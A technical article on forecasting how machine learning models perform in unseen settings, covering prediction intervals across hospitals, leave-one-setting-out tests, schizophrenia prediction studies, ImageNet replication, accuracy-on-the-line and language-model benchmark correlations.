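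The same calculation gives the probability that accuracy at a new hospital will fall below a chosen minimum. On the ordinary scale, a minimum of 0.80 is 1.33 forecast standard errors below the mean, which corresponds to a probability of 12% under the t distribution. The logit scale gives 13%. A company that can't guarantee 80% accuracy could still tell a buyer that the risk of falling short is roughly one in eight.

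The two scales agree less well about rare events. The probability of an accuracy below 0.70 is 0.9% on the ordinary scale and 2.3% on the logit scale. Accuracy was not near 0.70 at any of the six hospitals, so we can't tell from the data which estimate is closer to the truth, and both depend mostly on the assumed shape of the distribution.

### Leaving out one setting at a time

The discussion so far has assumed that the detector was finished before the company tested it. But a developer with data from, say, six hospitals often wants to train on all of them too. Ordinary cross-validation splits the patients at random, trains on most of them and tests on the rest. Each hospital then has patients in both the training and test sets, so anything the model learned about a particular hospital can raise its score.

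Leave-one-setting-out testing splits the data by hospital instead. The developer trains on five hospitals, tests on the sixth, and repeats this until each hospital has been the test hospital once. Every score then comes from a hospital that was new to the model, and the developer can put the six scores into the prediction interval formula.

The result is less exact than it looks. The scores are not fully independent, because any two of the training sets share four of their five hospitals. They also come from six different models, while the company will probably sell a seventh, trained on all the data.

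Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, used the idea to compare two kinds of model. The task was to predict the guaranteed amount of money that a person would value as much as a given lottery, and each setting was a different pool of experimental subjects. They trained the models on some pools, tested them on others, and combined the errors from many such splits. They divided each error by a proxy for the lowest error that any of their methods could reach in the new pool, so a ratio of 1 meant no loss from moving to that pool.

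Within a single pool, flexible machine learning methods slightly outperformed standard economic theories in most cases. Across pools, the 81% forecast interval ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for cumulative prospect theory, an economic model, and from 1.02 to 6.42 for a random forest, a flexible method that averages many decision trees. The intervals overlap, so the economic model would not do better in every new pool, but its bad cases were much less severe. A company that had tested only within one pool would have picked the random forest, despite its greater risk of doing badly in a new one.

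The flexible methods seem to have done worse because the lotteries changed, which is a covariate shift. When Andrews and colleagues kept only the pools that had faced the same lotteries, the intervals for all the methods were nearly identical, so the flexible methods did no worse when only people's answers changed.

### Forecasts without a normal curve

The intervals of Andrews and colleagues do not assume that performance is normally distributed. A simple version of the argument uses only ranks. If the seventh hospital is drawn in the same way as the first six, its score is equally likely to take any of the seven places in the ranking. It therefore has a one in seven chance (14%) of scoring below the current lowest score, 0.79, and a five in seven chance (71%) of landing between 0.79 and the current highest, 0.91.

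Six hospitals are too few for a 95% claim with this method. The company would need 19 hospitals to say with 95% confidence that a new one will do better than the worst so far, and 39 to say that it will fall between the worst and the best. The earlier formula reached 95% with six only because it assumed a shape for the distribution.

Conformal prediction applies this reasoning to single cases. For each patient, it produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The standard method requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint distribution. Patients grouped by hospital are not exchangeable, because two from the same hospital tend to be more alike than two from different ones.

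*Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) distinguishes predictions for another patient at a hospital already in the data from predictions for a patient at a new hospital. The first kind needs only that hospital's own records, while the second requires treating the hospitals themselves as random draws. One simple way to restore exchangeability is to pick one patient at random from each hospital, but this discards most of the data. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, use a weaker condition suited to groups, which they call hierarchical exchangeability.

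The basic guarantee is an average over hospitals and patients together. A method could be right for 98% of patients at nine hospitals out of ten and 68% at the tenth, and still reach 95% overall. For data with independent repeated measurements, Lee and colleagues construct prediction sets with a stronger guarantee that limits such differences. These sets are only slightly wider if the underlying model is accurate, but much wider if it is poorly calibrated. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) extends the approach to a new group that already has some observations, such as a hospital that has labelled a few dozen of its X-rays.

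### The assumption behind all of these methods

Every forecast so far relies on the seventh hospital being drawn in the same way as the first six. Brantner, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) state this assumption openly in *Precision Mental Health*, where they combine four trials of two antidepressants to predict which drug would suit patients of the Duke health system. They assume that the trials and Duke were all drawn from one "superpopulation" of settings. This is a strong assumption, since trials select and monitor their patients more closely than ordinary clinics do.

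Clark, Rott and colleagues (2023), in *Causally-Interpretable Random-Effects Meta-Analysis*, defend this assumption as "our best guess" about why studies differ when nothing more is known, without claiming that it is literally true. If an analyst knows that a detector does worse on inpatients, for example, they can adjust the forecast for a new hospital to account for its share of inpatients, and $\tau^2$ then describes only the remaining differences.

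The assumption fails most easily because of how the test sites are chosen. If all six are university hospitals that volunteered, use the same make of scanner and employ radiologists with similar training, their results will probably be too good and too similar. The prediction interval for a small rural hospital would then be too narrow and centred too high, and no one could tell this from the six results. Andrews and colleagues also derive a modified procedure for a target drawn from a different distribution than the training settings, but forecasts for settings unlike any tested require further assumptions.

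### Schizophrenia models in new trials

Patients with schizophrenia respond very differently to the same drugs, so psychiatrists want to predict who will improve. In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024) used five international trials of antipsychotic drugs to test whether models that predict improvement in one trial also predict it in another. The trials included 1,513 patients with usable results. One trial was of teenagers, one of older adults and one of people in their first episode. The models used up to 217 facts about each patient at the start of the trial to predict remission after four weeks.

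The study measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of remissions and the share of non-remissions that a model identifies correctly. Guessing gives 0.5 no matter how common remission is.

| Where the researchers tested the models | Mean balanced accuracy | Range | Results clearly above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the patients used for training | 0.72 | 0.66 to 0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| On held-out patients from the same trial | 0.60 | 0.56 to 0.67 | 3 of 5 |
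| On a different trial | 0.54 | 0.48 to 0.61 | 3 of 20 |
| On the fifth trial, after training on the other four | 0.54 | 0.50 to 0.58 | 2 of 5 |

The paper's abstract contrasts high accuracy within a trial with chance performance outside it. The high figure, 0.72, comes from patients the models had already seen, so it is not a fair estimate of accuracy on new patients. It is fairer to compare 0.60 with 0.54. Even the 0.60 may be slightly too high, because the researchers used the same cross-validation to choose the best of 400 versions of each model.

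Models trained on four pooled trials scored no better on a new trial than models trained on one, despite having several times as much data from more varied patients. The spread of the five pooled results also gives little information about how much performance varies between trials. The results span only 8 points, and sampling error alone could produce a standard error of up to about 6 points in the trial of older adults, where only 24 of 99 patients went into remission. The results are therefore consistent with models that performed about equally poorly in every trial.

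Chekroud and colleagues suggested three explanations: patients may differ too much between trials, the trials may not have collected the right data, or outcomes may depend too much on the circumstances of each trial. In *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025) proposed another explanation, that a model with 217 predictors and at most about 1,400 training patients can fit noise in the useless predictors and miss the weak signal in the useful ones.

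They tested this on 18 placebo-controlled trials, including the five from the earlier study. They mixed patients from all the trials before splitting them, so differences between trials could not lower the scores. With 33 predictors, mainly the patients' initial symptom ratings, Chekroud and colleagues' main type of model averaged 0.58. Adding 184 predictors of random noise lowered the average to 0.54, the same as in the earlier study. A random forest's score fell from 0.61 to 0.53.

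They also repeated the leave-one-trial-out test with a combination of five models and far more training data. Results for 16 of the 18 trials fell within the 95% range expected from random splits of the same size. If trials made no difference and the results were independent, two or more would fall outside that range about 23% of the time, so this is at most weak evidence that performance varies between trials. The combined model reached a balanced accuracy of 0.63 on held-out patients and 0.68 on three further trials not used in training. Those three had no placebo group and fewer dropouts, so they may have been easier to predict. Hieronymus and colleagues call these results far from clinically useful and note that part of the success may be trivial, since patients who start close to the cut-off for remission are more likely to cross it.

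The reply weakens the claim that predictions of this kind can't carry over between trials, but leave-one-setting-out testing still correctly forecast that those particular models would do badly in a new trial. It couldn't show whether they would do badly because the setting changed or because they were weak everywhere. To tell which, a developer also needs a test on held-out patients from familiar settings, with models trained on the same number of patients.

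Other psychiatric models have had mixed results. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* reports models of antipsychotic response trained on 594 people with established schizophrenia and 323 with a first episode of psychosis. Balanced accuracy for remission was 62.4% to 69% within the two groups and 63.5% to 65.7% when each model was tested on the other group, so it barely fell. But two groups are too few for a useful estimate of between-setting variance. The t multiplier is 12.7, so almost any result in a third setting would be compatible with the first two. *Predicting conversion to psychosis using machine learning* tested a model that predicts which high-risk patients will develop psychosis. In a second dataset, the model did better than chance but worse than in the first. The paper also cites an earlier model whose accuracy fell from 85% to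 73% when it was tested on a second dataset.

### How large the fall usually is

A company that has tested at only one hospital cannot estimate $\tau^2$ from its own data. It could borrow an estimate from the record of similar models, if the record were good enough. *Metadata Insufficiency and Reporting Deficits in Medical AI Generalization* (2026) attempts this for medical imaging. It reports a median fall in AUC of 0.09 across 100 studies that tested a model both internally and on outside data. The middle half of the falls lay between about 0.05 and 0.12, and among studies of CT scans the change ranged from a gain of 0.05 to a loss of 0.21.

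These figures deserve little weight. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and its account of the search is hard to believe, because ten years of literature supposedly yielded exactly 100 records, all of which qualified. The three falls for chest X-rays described earlier are similar in size (roughly 0.05 to 0.09), but three examples can't confirm a median, and published comparisons are not a random sample of all models.

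If the preprint's figures are right, a buyer who sees an internal AUC of 0.90 should expect about 0.81 elsewhere, with a 50% chance that the result falls between 0.78 and 0.85. The preprint also tested whether the size of the fall could be predicted from 13 commonly reported facts, including the number of training images, the type of model and whether the training data came from several institutions. These predictions were worse than assuming the average fall for every study. With only 100 studies, the analysis could have missed modest effects, but it doesn't support adjusting the forecast because a model had a large training set.

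## Do classifiers that do well on one dataset do well on others?

A buyer who has only one test result for a detector can also look at how other models have scored. If many models have run on the same two datasets, and those that scored higher on one also scored higher on the other, then a new model's score on one is evidence of how it will score on the other. Most evidence of this kind comes from image classifiers.

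Liao and colleagues distinguish two kinds of transfer. Algorithm transfer occurs when a particular method that outperforms its competitors on one learning problem also outperforms them on another. For example, ResNet, a design for image classifiers, beat the older VGG design on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Learning problem transfer occurs when, across methods in general, higher scores on one learning problem go with higher scores on another. The two sets of scores may rise together throughout, rise together only up to a point, or be unrelated. Liao and colleagues expect more transfer between learning problems that are close in the task hierarchy, such as two collections of everyday photographs, than between distant ones.

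Researchers can study transfer by running finished models on new data, as a hospital would, or by training the same designs from scratch on the new data. Retraining helps developers choose a design, but it provides little evidence of how a finished model will perform in a new place.

### A second test set for ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tried to build a new test set that matched the original as closely as possible. They collected photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period. Paid online workers then picked the images that showed each class, following instructions based on the original ones. The researchers tested dozens of existing classifiers on 10,000 of the new images. Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models' ranking barely changed.

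| Model | Accuracy on the original images | Accuracy on the new images | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors (a method older than neural networks for this task) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

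The models that changed places at the top had almost equal scores. Accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on a similar copy of the CIFAR-10 test set, again with few changes in the models' order.

Recht and colleagues split the rise in error into three parts. Let $P$ be the distribution behind the original images and $Q$ the one behind the new images, and let $\hat R_{\text{old}}$ and $\hat R_{\text{new}}$ be a model's measured errors on the two test sets. Then

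$$\hat R_{\text{new}} - \hat R_{\text{old}} = \underbrace{(\hat R_{\text{new}} - R_Q)}_{\text{sampling error}} + \underbrace{(R_Q - R_P)}_{\text{distribution shift}} + \underbrace{(R_P - \hat R_{\text{old}})}_{\text{overfitting to the test set}}$$

Sampling error on 10,000 images is at most about one point either way, so it can't explain the drop. Overfitting to the test set would probably have hurt the newest models most, because their developers had more years to tune against the same images. But the better models lost slightly less. Each extra point of accuracy on the original images corresponded to 1.11 extra points on the new ones (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 1.19), or 1.69 on CIFAR-10. The results don't rule out that overfitting lowered every model's accuracy equally, but distribution shift is the more likely cause.

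The shift came from small details in how the images were selected. Recht and colleagues made three versions of the new test set from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs. The versions differed only in how many workers had to agree that an image showed its class. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower with the loosest rule, 3.2 points lower with a stricter one, and 2.1 points higher with the strictest. This 14-point range is about as wide as the gap between the best and worst neural networks in the study, excluding AlexNet and a few models of similar accuracy.

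Agreement between workers doesn't fully explain why the models did worse on the new images. On average, 73% of workers selected each image in the hardest version, and 71% selected each original image that the researchers mixed into the same exercise. By this measure, the two sets should have been about equally easy. Recht and colleagues could not say what made the new images harder for the models. In a small trial with CIFAR-10, people did about as well on the new images as on the old.

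### Accuracy on the line

A test set built to replicate another is only a mild shift. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same regularity under larger shifts, using more than 3,000 trained models. Each of their graphs compares one pair of datasets, with a point for each model. The horizontal axis shows accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution, and the vertical axis shows accuracy on the shifted data.

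Both axes use the probit scale. The probit of an accuracy $p$, written $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$. An accuracy of 50% has a probit of 0, 84% has a probit of about 1, and 98% has a probit of about 2. Like the logit scale, the probit scale has no upper or lower limit. A straight line fits these data better on the probit scale than on the ordinary scale. The line Recht and colleagues fitted on the ordinary scale predicts 66.7% for ResNet-152 on the new images, close to its actual 67.0%, but only 18.8% for Fisher vectors, which scored 24.1%.

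On the probit scale, the points for most pairs of datasets lay close to a straight line. In the table, $R^2$ is the share of the variation in probit scores on the shifted data that the line accounts for.

| Training data | Shifted data | $R^2$ | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A copy of its test set, CIFAR-10.2 | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, which uses ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes | 0.991 | 949 |
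| CIFAR-10 | Test images with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | The copy by Recht and colleagues | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, scored on the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife photographs from automatic cameras | Photographs from cameras in new places, for models trained on ImageNet first | 0.881 | 66 |
| The same wildlife photographs | The same new cameras, for models trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

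The satellite and wildlife data come from WILDS, a collection of datasets with shifts that occur in real use. The models included modern neural networks and much simpler methods, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the labels of the most similar training images. On CIFAR-10 and its copy, changing a network's size, stopping its training early or giving it only 1% of the training images moved it along the line but not off it.

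Training on other data can move a model off the line. Networks trained on ImageNet and then on the wildlife photographs followed a different line from networks trained only on the wildlife photographs. On the satellite images, networks with and without ImageNet training followed the same line. Miller and colleagues suggest that training on ImageNet, which shows objects from many viewpoints, may help with new wildlife cameras but not with satellite images, which are all taken from directly above.

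Camelyon17, also from WILDS, is the exception most relevant to hospitals. Models must detect tumours in small patches of breast cancer tissue, and the shifted data come from a hospital absent from the training set, with its own staining and imaging methods. Among models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to about 95%. The variation remained large when the researchers averaged each model's accuracy over ten training runs. Randomly altering the training images, a common way to make models less sensitive to such differences, reduced the variation but did not remove it.

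### Why the scores might follow a line

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model in which a line appears. Suppose each classifier has a single skill level $s$ and each image a single difficulty $t$, and the classifier is right with probability $\Phi(s-t)$. If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean $m$ and variance $v^2$, the classifier's accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-m}{\sqrt{1+v^2}}\right)$$

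The probit of this accuracy is the fraction in brackets, which increases linearly with $s$. A second test set has its own $m$ and $v$, but the probit of accuracy on it also increases linearly with $s$, so plotting one probit against the other gives a straight line. The argument depends on each classifier having a single skill level. A detector that could use either signs of disease or a scanner mark would need two skill levels, and a new hospital could change the value of one without affecting the other.

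Miller and colleagues derive the line from the geometry of the data instead. There are two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and the inputs in each class are scattered around a centre $y\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. The shift multiplies $\mu$ by $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ by $\gamma$, and also adds a step of length $\beta$ to $\mu$ in a random direction $\Delta$. For a linear classifier with weights $\theta$, this gives

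$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{old accuracy}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

The first term is a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. The last term varies between classifiers, which would scatter the points around that line. But in high dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one, so this term shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions.

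The derivation requires the direction of the shift to be unrelated to the classifiers. An adversary who knew the classifiers could choose a direction that hurt some of them far more than others. A shift that breaks a shortcut would also violate this requirement, because the weights of any classifier that uses the shortcut point partly in the shortcut's direction.

The model also predicts a line if the shift changes the scatter by the same factor in all directions, but not if it changes the scatter's shape. Miller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 images. Real images vary more in some directions than others, so adding noise of equal strength in every direction changes the shape, and this gave an $R^2$ of only 0.44. Noise with the same correlations between pixels as the images gave 0.93. The model thus explains at least one of the exceptions, though real images are far more complicated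 than the two round clouds of points it assumes.

### From a known score to a forecast

Two results from the ImageNet table are enough to show how a line produces a forecast. AlexNet's accuracies of 56.5% and 44.0% have probits of 0.164 and −0.151, and ResNet-152's accuracies of 78.3% and 67.0% have probits of 0.782 and 0.440. The line through these two points is

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}) = 0.955\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{old accuracy}) - 0.307$$

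PNASNet's original accuracy of 82.9% has a probit of 0.950, so the line predicts a probit of $0.955\times0.950-0.307=0.600$ on the new images, which is an accuracy of 72.6%. Its actual accuracy on them was 72.2%. For Fisher vectors, the line predicts 25.1%, and the actual accuracy was 24.1%. A real analysis would fit the line to many models and use the scatter around it to set a margin of error.

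Fitting a line requires test results from other models on the shifted data, so the method can forecast how a new model will do under a known shift, but not how any model will do under an unknown one. Miller and colleagues think it reasonable to expect a line under shifts similar to those where one has already been found. The line's slope and height may still differ. A line fit the results well on each of the three versions of the ImageNet copy, for example, but average accuracy differed by up to 14 points between versions.

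The new model also has to resemble the models used to fit the line. Miller and colleagues' main conjecture is that forecasts will be within one percentage point for some well-studied shifts, but it covers only models trained in the standard way on the original training data alone. When they tested ImageNet classifiers on CIFAR-10 without any CIFAR-10 training, the classifiers followed a different line, with a smaller drop in accuracy from the original test set to its copy.

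When models vary widely in quality, a high $R^2$ can also make predictions look more precise than they are. Among models with nearly equal scores, the scatter around the line may determine their order on the second dataset, as it did for PNASNet and NASNet. D'Amour and colleagues' 50 copies of ResNet-50, whose scores were nearly identical, are an extreme case.

### When higher scores go with lower ones elsewhere

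The line can also slope downwards, so that the models with the best test scores do worst on new data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, produced this result by combining wrong labels with a shortcut. Their models had to sort coloured images of handwritten digits into those below five and the rest. Colour partly predicted the label in training but was less reliable in the shifted data. The researchers corrupted some of the training labels and trained networks until they fitted every label, including the wrong ones. Networks that were more accurate on the original test data were also more accurate on the shifted data when few labels were wrong, but less accurate on it when many were.

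They repeated the experiment with more than 400 networks on satellite images, after making the region of the world predict the label and corrupting labels with a probability of 0.5. The relationship was negative for networks that had memorised all the labels and positive for networks trained on clean labels. It was also positive, but weaker, for networks that had not fully fitted the corrupted labels, for example because training stopped early.

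Sanyal and colleagues explain this through nuisance features, which are input properties unrelated to the task. Features that indicate the class can't account for a wrong label, so a model that fits wrong labels must give weight to nuisance features. These weights may do little harm on familiar data. But if a shift moves many nuisance features in a direction that favours wrong answers, their small effects add up. For $k$ such features, the combined effect grows in proportion to $k$ while its random variation grows only with $\sqrt{k}$, so correct answers become increasingly likely to become wrong. In Sanyal and colleagues' simulations with wrong labels, a larger training set raised accuracy on familiar data but lowered it on shifted data, because it also contained more wrong labels to memorise.

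These experiments prove that accuracy on the line is not a general law, but they give little evidence of how often it fails, because the researchers added the shortcuts and wrong labels themselves. Some chest X-ray collections also have both unreliable labels and shortcuts such as chest drains, so it would be useful for a buyer to ask whether the developer trained the detector until it had memorised its labels.

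Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found a negative relationship between performance on familiar data and performance on other data in several real datasets. They point out that researchers can easily miss such cases if they train many versions of a model and keep only the one that scores best on familiar data, because they discard the versions that would have done best elsewhere. Sanyal and colleagues read these results as evidence that the relationship is still positive in most cases.

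A more basic objection is that a good line may appear precisely because the shift leaves a shortcut intact. Imagine that colour matches the label in 90% of the training data, 80% of a second dataset and 10% of a third. A model that uses only shape is right 75% of the time on all three. A model that follows colour on a randomly chosen share $q$ of the images and shape on the rest has accuracies, in percent, of

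$$75+15q, \qquad 75+5q, \qquad 75-65q$$

Across models with different values of $q$, accuracy on the second dataset rises exactly linearly with accuracy on the training distribution. The model that relies entirely on colour scores 10% on the third dataset, but a researcher who had only the other two datasets would conclude that it was the best.

*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports results of this kind with coloured digits. Classifiers trained with standard methods kept high accuracy on data where colour predicted the label in the usual direction, but did poorly where the direction was reversed. The gap between the median and the worst accuracy was still large after adding another dataset with the usual direction, but much smaller after adding one with the reversed direction.

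The objection affects claims that a model is robust, but not forecasts for shifts like those already tested, because the shortcut will probably keep working under those shifts. If every model follows the line on a set of tests, those tests may not distinguish a model that has learned the task from one that uses a shortcut, and may even give the model that uses the shortcut a higher score. There is less reason to expect a line on tests where the shortcut fails or reverses. Camelyon17 may be such a test, though Miller and colleagues did not establish why its results vary so much.

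### Does a good design stay good after retraining?

In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) compared 16 neural networks on 12 image datasets other than ImageNet, of subjects such as food, cars, pets and textures. They adapted each network to each dataset in three ways and correlated the network's ImageNet accuracy with its average accuracy over the 12 datasets, both on the logit scale.

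| How the network learned the new dataset | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| ImageNet network kept fixed, with only a new final layer trained | 0.99 |
| ImageNet network retrained throughout on the new dataset | 0.96 |
| Same design trained from scratch on the new dataset | 0.55 |

Freiesleben and Zezulka cite this study as evidence that ImageNet rankings carry over almost perfectly. This is fair for the networks that started from ImageNet training, but the result was much weaker for networks trained from scratch, and it depended on the amount of data. For those networks, the correlation was 0.86 on the larger datasets but only 0.29 on the seven with fewer than 10,000 examples, which was not statistically significant.

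Kornblith and colleagues found the correlation of 0.99 using 16 networks that they had trained on ImageNet with the same settings. When they instead used publicly available versions and kept them fixed, the correlation was low and not statistically significant. The developers of some public versions had used settings that changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one point but made the networks much worse starting points for other datasets. For one family of networks, the effect on other datasets was about as large as the difference between the best and worst of the 16.

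Progress on ImageNet seems to help less with medical images, which are less like everyday photographs. Liao and colleagues describe a study of CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays, in which training on ImageNet first improved performance, but networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were not likely to do better on the X-rays. A hospital therefore shouldn't assume that a detector is more accurate on X-rays because it uses the latest image network.

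ImageNot, a dataset that Salaudeen and Hardt made as an alternative to ImageNet, gives a more favourable result for everyday images. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that Salaudeen and Hardt retrained six designs on it, each of which had raised the best score on ImageNet in its time, and found gains similar in size to those on ImageNet. Scores were much lower than on ImageNet, but the order of the designs was stable. Salaudeen and Hardt argue that a stable order is enough for a benchmark to guide engineering progress. Their argument supports the choice of designs that researchers made using ImageNet, but it doesn't show that a classifier trained on ImageNet will work well on other photographs.

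Methods designed to cope with distribution shift have a weaker record of algorithm transfer. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared such methods under equal conditions on seven datasets, each with data from several settings. Ordinary training, which minimises the average error on the training data, did as well as the best of them when carried out carefully. The comparison doesn't cover newer methods, but it shows how easily a method can appear better because of unequal experimental conditions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argue that a method of this kind is incomplete without a rule for choosing between its trained versions, since developers have no data from the new setting to guide the choice.

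### Rankings and absolute scores

A classifier's absolute score on one dataset is a poor predictor of its score on another, and no standard adjustment can correct for the difference. Even on copies of ImageNet made from the same source, the average change ranged from a 12-point drop to a 2-point gain. A buyer who knows how other models did on the shifted data can correct a score with a fitted line. Otherwise, the prediction intervals described earlier are a better guide, provided the developer has tested the detector in enough settings.

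Rankings carry over much better, but mainly between models that learned from the same data and have clearly different scores. Detectors from two companies have often learned from different data. In the study by Zech and colleagues, for example, a comparison at Mount Sinai or at NIH would have favoured the detector trained on local X-rays. A developer choosing between versions of its own detector is more likely to have trained them all on the same X-rays.

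Rankings can also change between datasets when the data are tabular, meaning each case is a row of numbers or categories. In the lottery predictions studied by Andrews and colleagues, the flexible methods did slightly better within one pool but had a greater risk of large errors in new pools with different lotteries, even though both kinds of model had trained on the same data. A small lead on familiar data is therefore weak evidence for choosing one model over another when the inputs are likely to change.

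## Do results carry over between tests of language models and agents?

Performance is harder to forecast for language models than for image classifiers. An image classifier usually does one task, and researchers usually know which photographs it trained on. A language model may answer medical questions, write code and summarise contracts, so a buyer may need a forecast for a task that no benchmark covers. Developers of leading models seldom publish their training data, so outsiders can't tell which tests resemble it. A model's score also depends on the prompt's wording and, for an agent, on the software that lets the model use tools and take actions.

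### One model on eight inference datasets

Natural language inference, the task on which BERT relied on word overlap, has an unusually large number of datasets. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) used eight of them to test whether a model that does well on one unfamiliar dataset also does well on others. They took seven models from two openly available families, OPT (up to 30 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts) and OLMo2 (up to 32 billion). They fine-tuned each model (trained it further) on 128 sentence pairs from either SNLI or MNLI, then tested it on the other seven datasets. They kept only pairs with two possible answers, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

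The table shows the largest model of each family after fine-tuning on SNLI, averaged over three runs.

| Test dataset | Content | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (familiar) | Sentences based on image captions | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | Ten genres of speech and writing | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | Science exam questions | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| RTE | General entailment | 70.7% | 70.9% |
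| HANS | Pairs on which word-overlap rules fail half the time | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| ANLI | Pairs that people wrote to fool models | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| WNLI | Pronouns that could refer to more than one thing | 52.0% | 73.9% |
| PAWS | Similar sentences with scrambled words | 49.7% | 69.6% |

OPT answered 86.0% of the MNLI questions correctly but did no better than guessing on PAWS. A researcher who tested only on MNLI would have rated OPT and OLMo2 about equal, but OPT scored 16 points higher on SciTail and 20 points lower on PAWS.

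Two tests can also agree simply because larger models tend to do better on many tests, or because accuracy on unfamiliar data tends to rise with accuracy on familiar data. Boglioni and colleagues removed both influences. To remove the effect of size, they saved copies of each model (checkpoints) at many points during fine-tuning and compared them only with other checkpoints of the same model. To remove the effect of accuracy on familiar data, they calculated partial correlations, which measure how two quantities vary together once the effect of a third has been removed.

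Let $s_t$ be the accuracy of checkpoint $t$ on familiar data and $s_t^d$ its accuracy on an unfamiliar dataset $d$. A curve $f^d$, fitted to the checkpoints, predicts the second from the first. The residual is the amount by which a checkpoint beats or misses that prediction, and the partial correlation between two datasets is the correlation between their residuals:

$$e_t^d = s_t^d - f^d(s_t), \qquad \rho^{d_1,d_2} = \mathrm{corr}(e^{d_1}, e^{d_2})$$

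Suppose checkpoints with 90% accuracy on SNLI usually score 60% on HANS and 55% on PAWS. A checkpoint with the same SNLI accuracy that scores 64% on HANS and 58% on PAWS has residuals of +4 and +3 points. If checkpoints that score higher on HANS than their SNLI accuracy predicts usually do so on PAWS too, the partial correlation between HANS and PAWS, controlling for SNLI, is positive.

Boglioni and colleagues found no stable pattern in the partial correlations between datasets. The same two datasets could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another. The correlations did not grow with model size, and fine-tuning on MNLI instead of SNLI made little difference.

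The study covers one task and no model above 32 billion parameters. Some of the instability may also be noise. OPT scored close to 50% on WNLI, ANLI and PAWS at every size, which left little real variation to correlate. Neighbouring checkpoints are also nearly the same model, so there are fewer effectively independent observations than checkpoints, and large positive or negative correlations can arise by chance. The results are strong evidence that a single unfamiliar dataset is not enough to judge a model, but weaker evidence that no stable relationships exist between such datasets.

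### The general capability factor

Results seem to carry over much more consistently in comparisons across many different models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculated rank correlations between benchmarks of mathematics, coding, reasoning and other skills. A rank correlation is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The median in Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones. A benchmark therefore typically predicted rankings in other categories almost as well as in its own.

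Psychologists found a similar pattern in human test scores a century ago and explained it with a general factor of intelligence. Researchers often look for such a factor in models using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. If one sum accounts for nearly all of that variation, most of the score table can be reconstructed from a single number per model.

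In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the first component accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found 79% for 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used a related method and found 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found only about half, using a broader dataset with many missing scores. These percentages aren't directly comparable because they depend on which models and benchmarks the researchers included.

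Epoch uses this regularity to combine 39 benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It also found a second, much smaller component that was barely distinguishable from noise. Models that scored high on this component were relatively good at agent tasks and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on it were all versions of Claude, made by Anthropic, which had concentrated on coding agents.

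Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a model that improves at one of them improves at all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look about the same in both worlds. Epoch considers the second component slight evidence for the contingent world.

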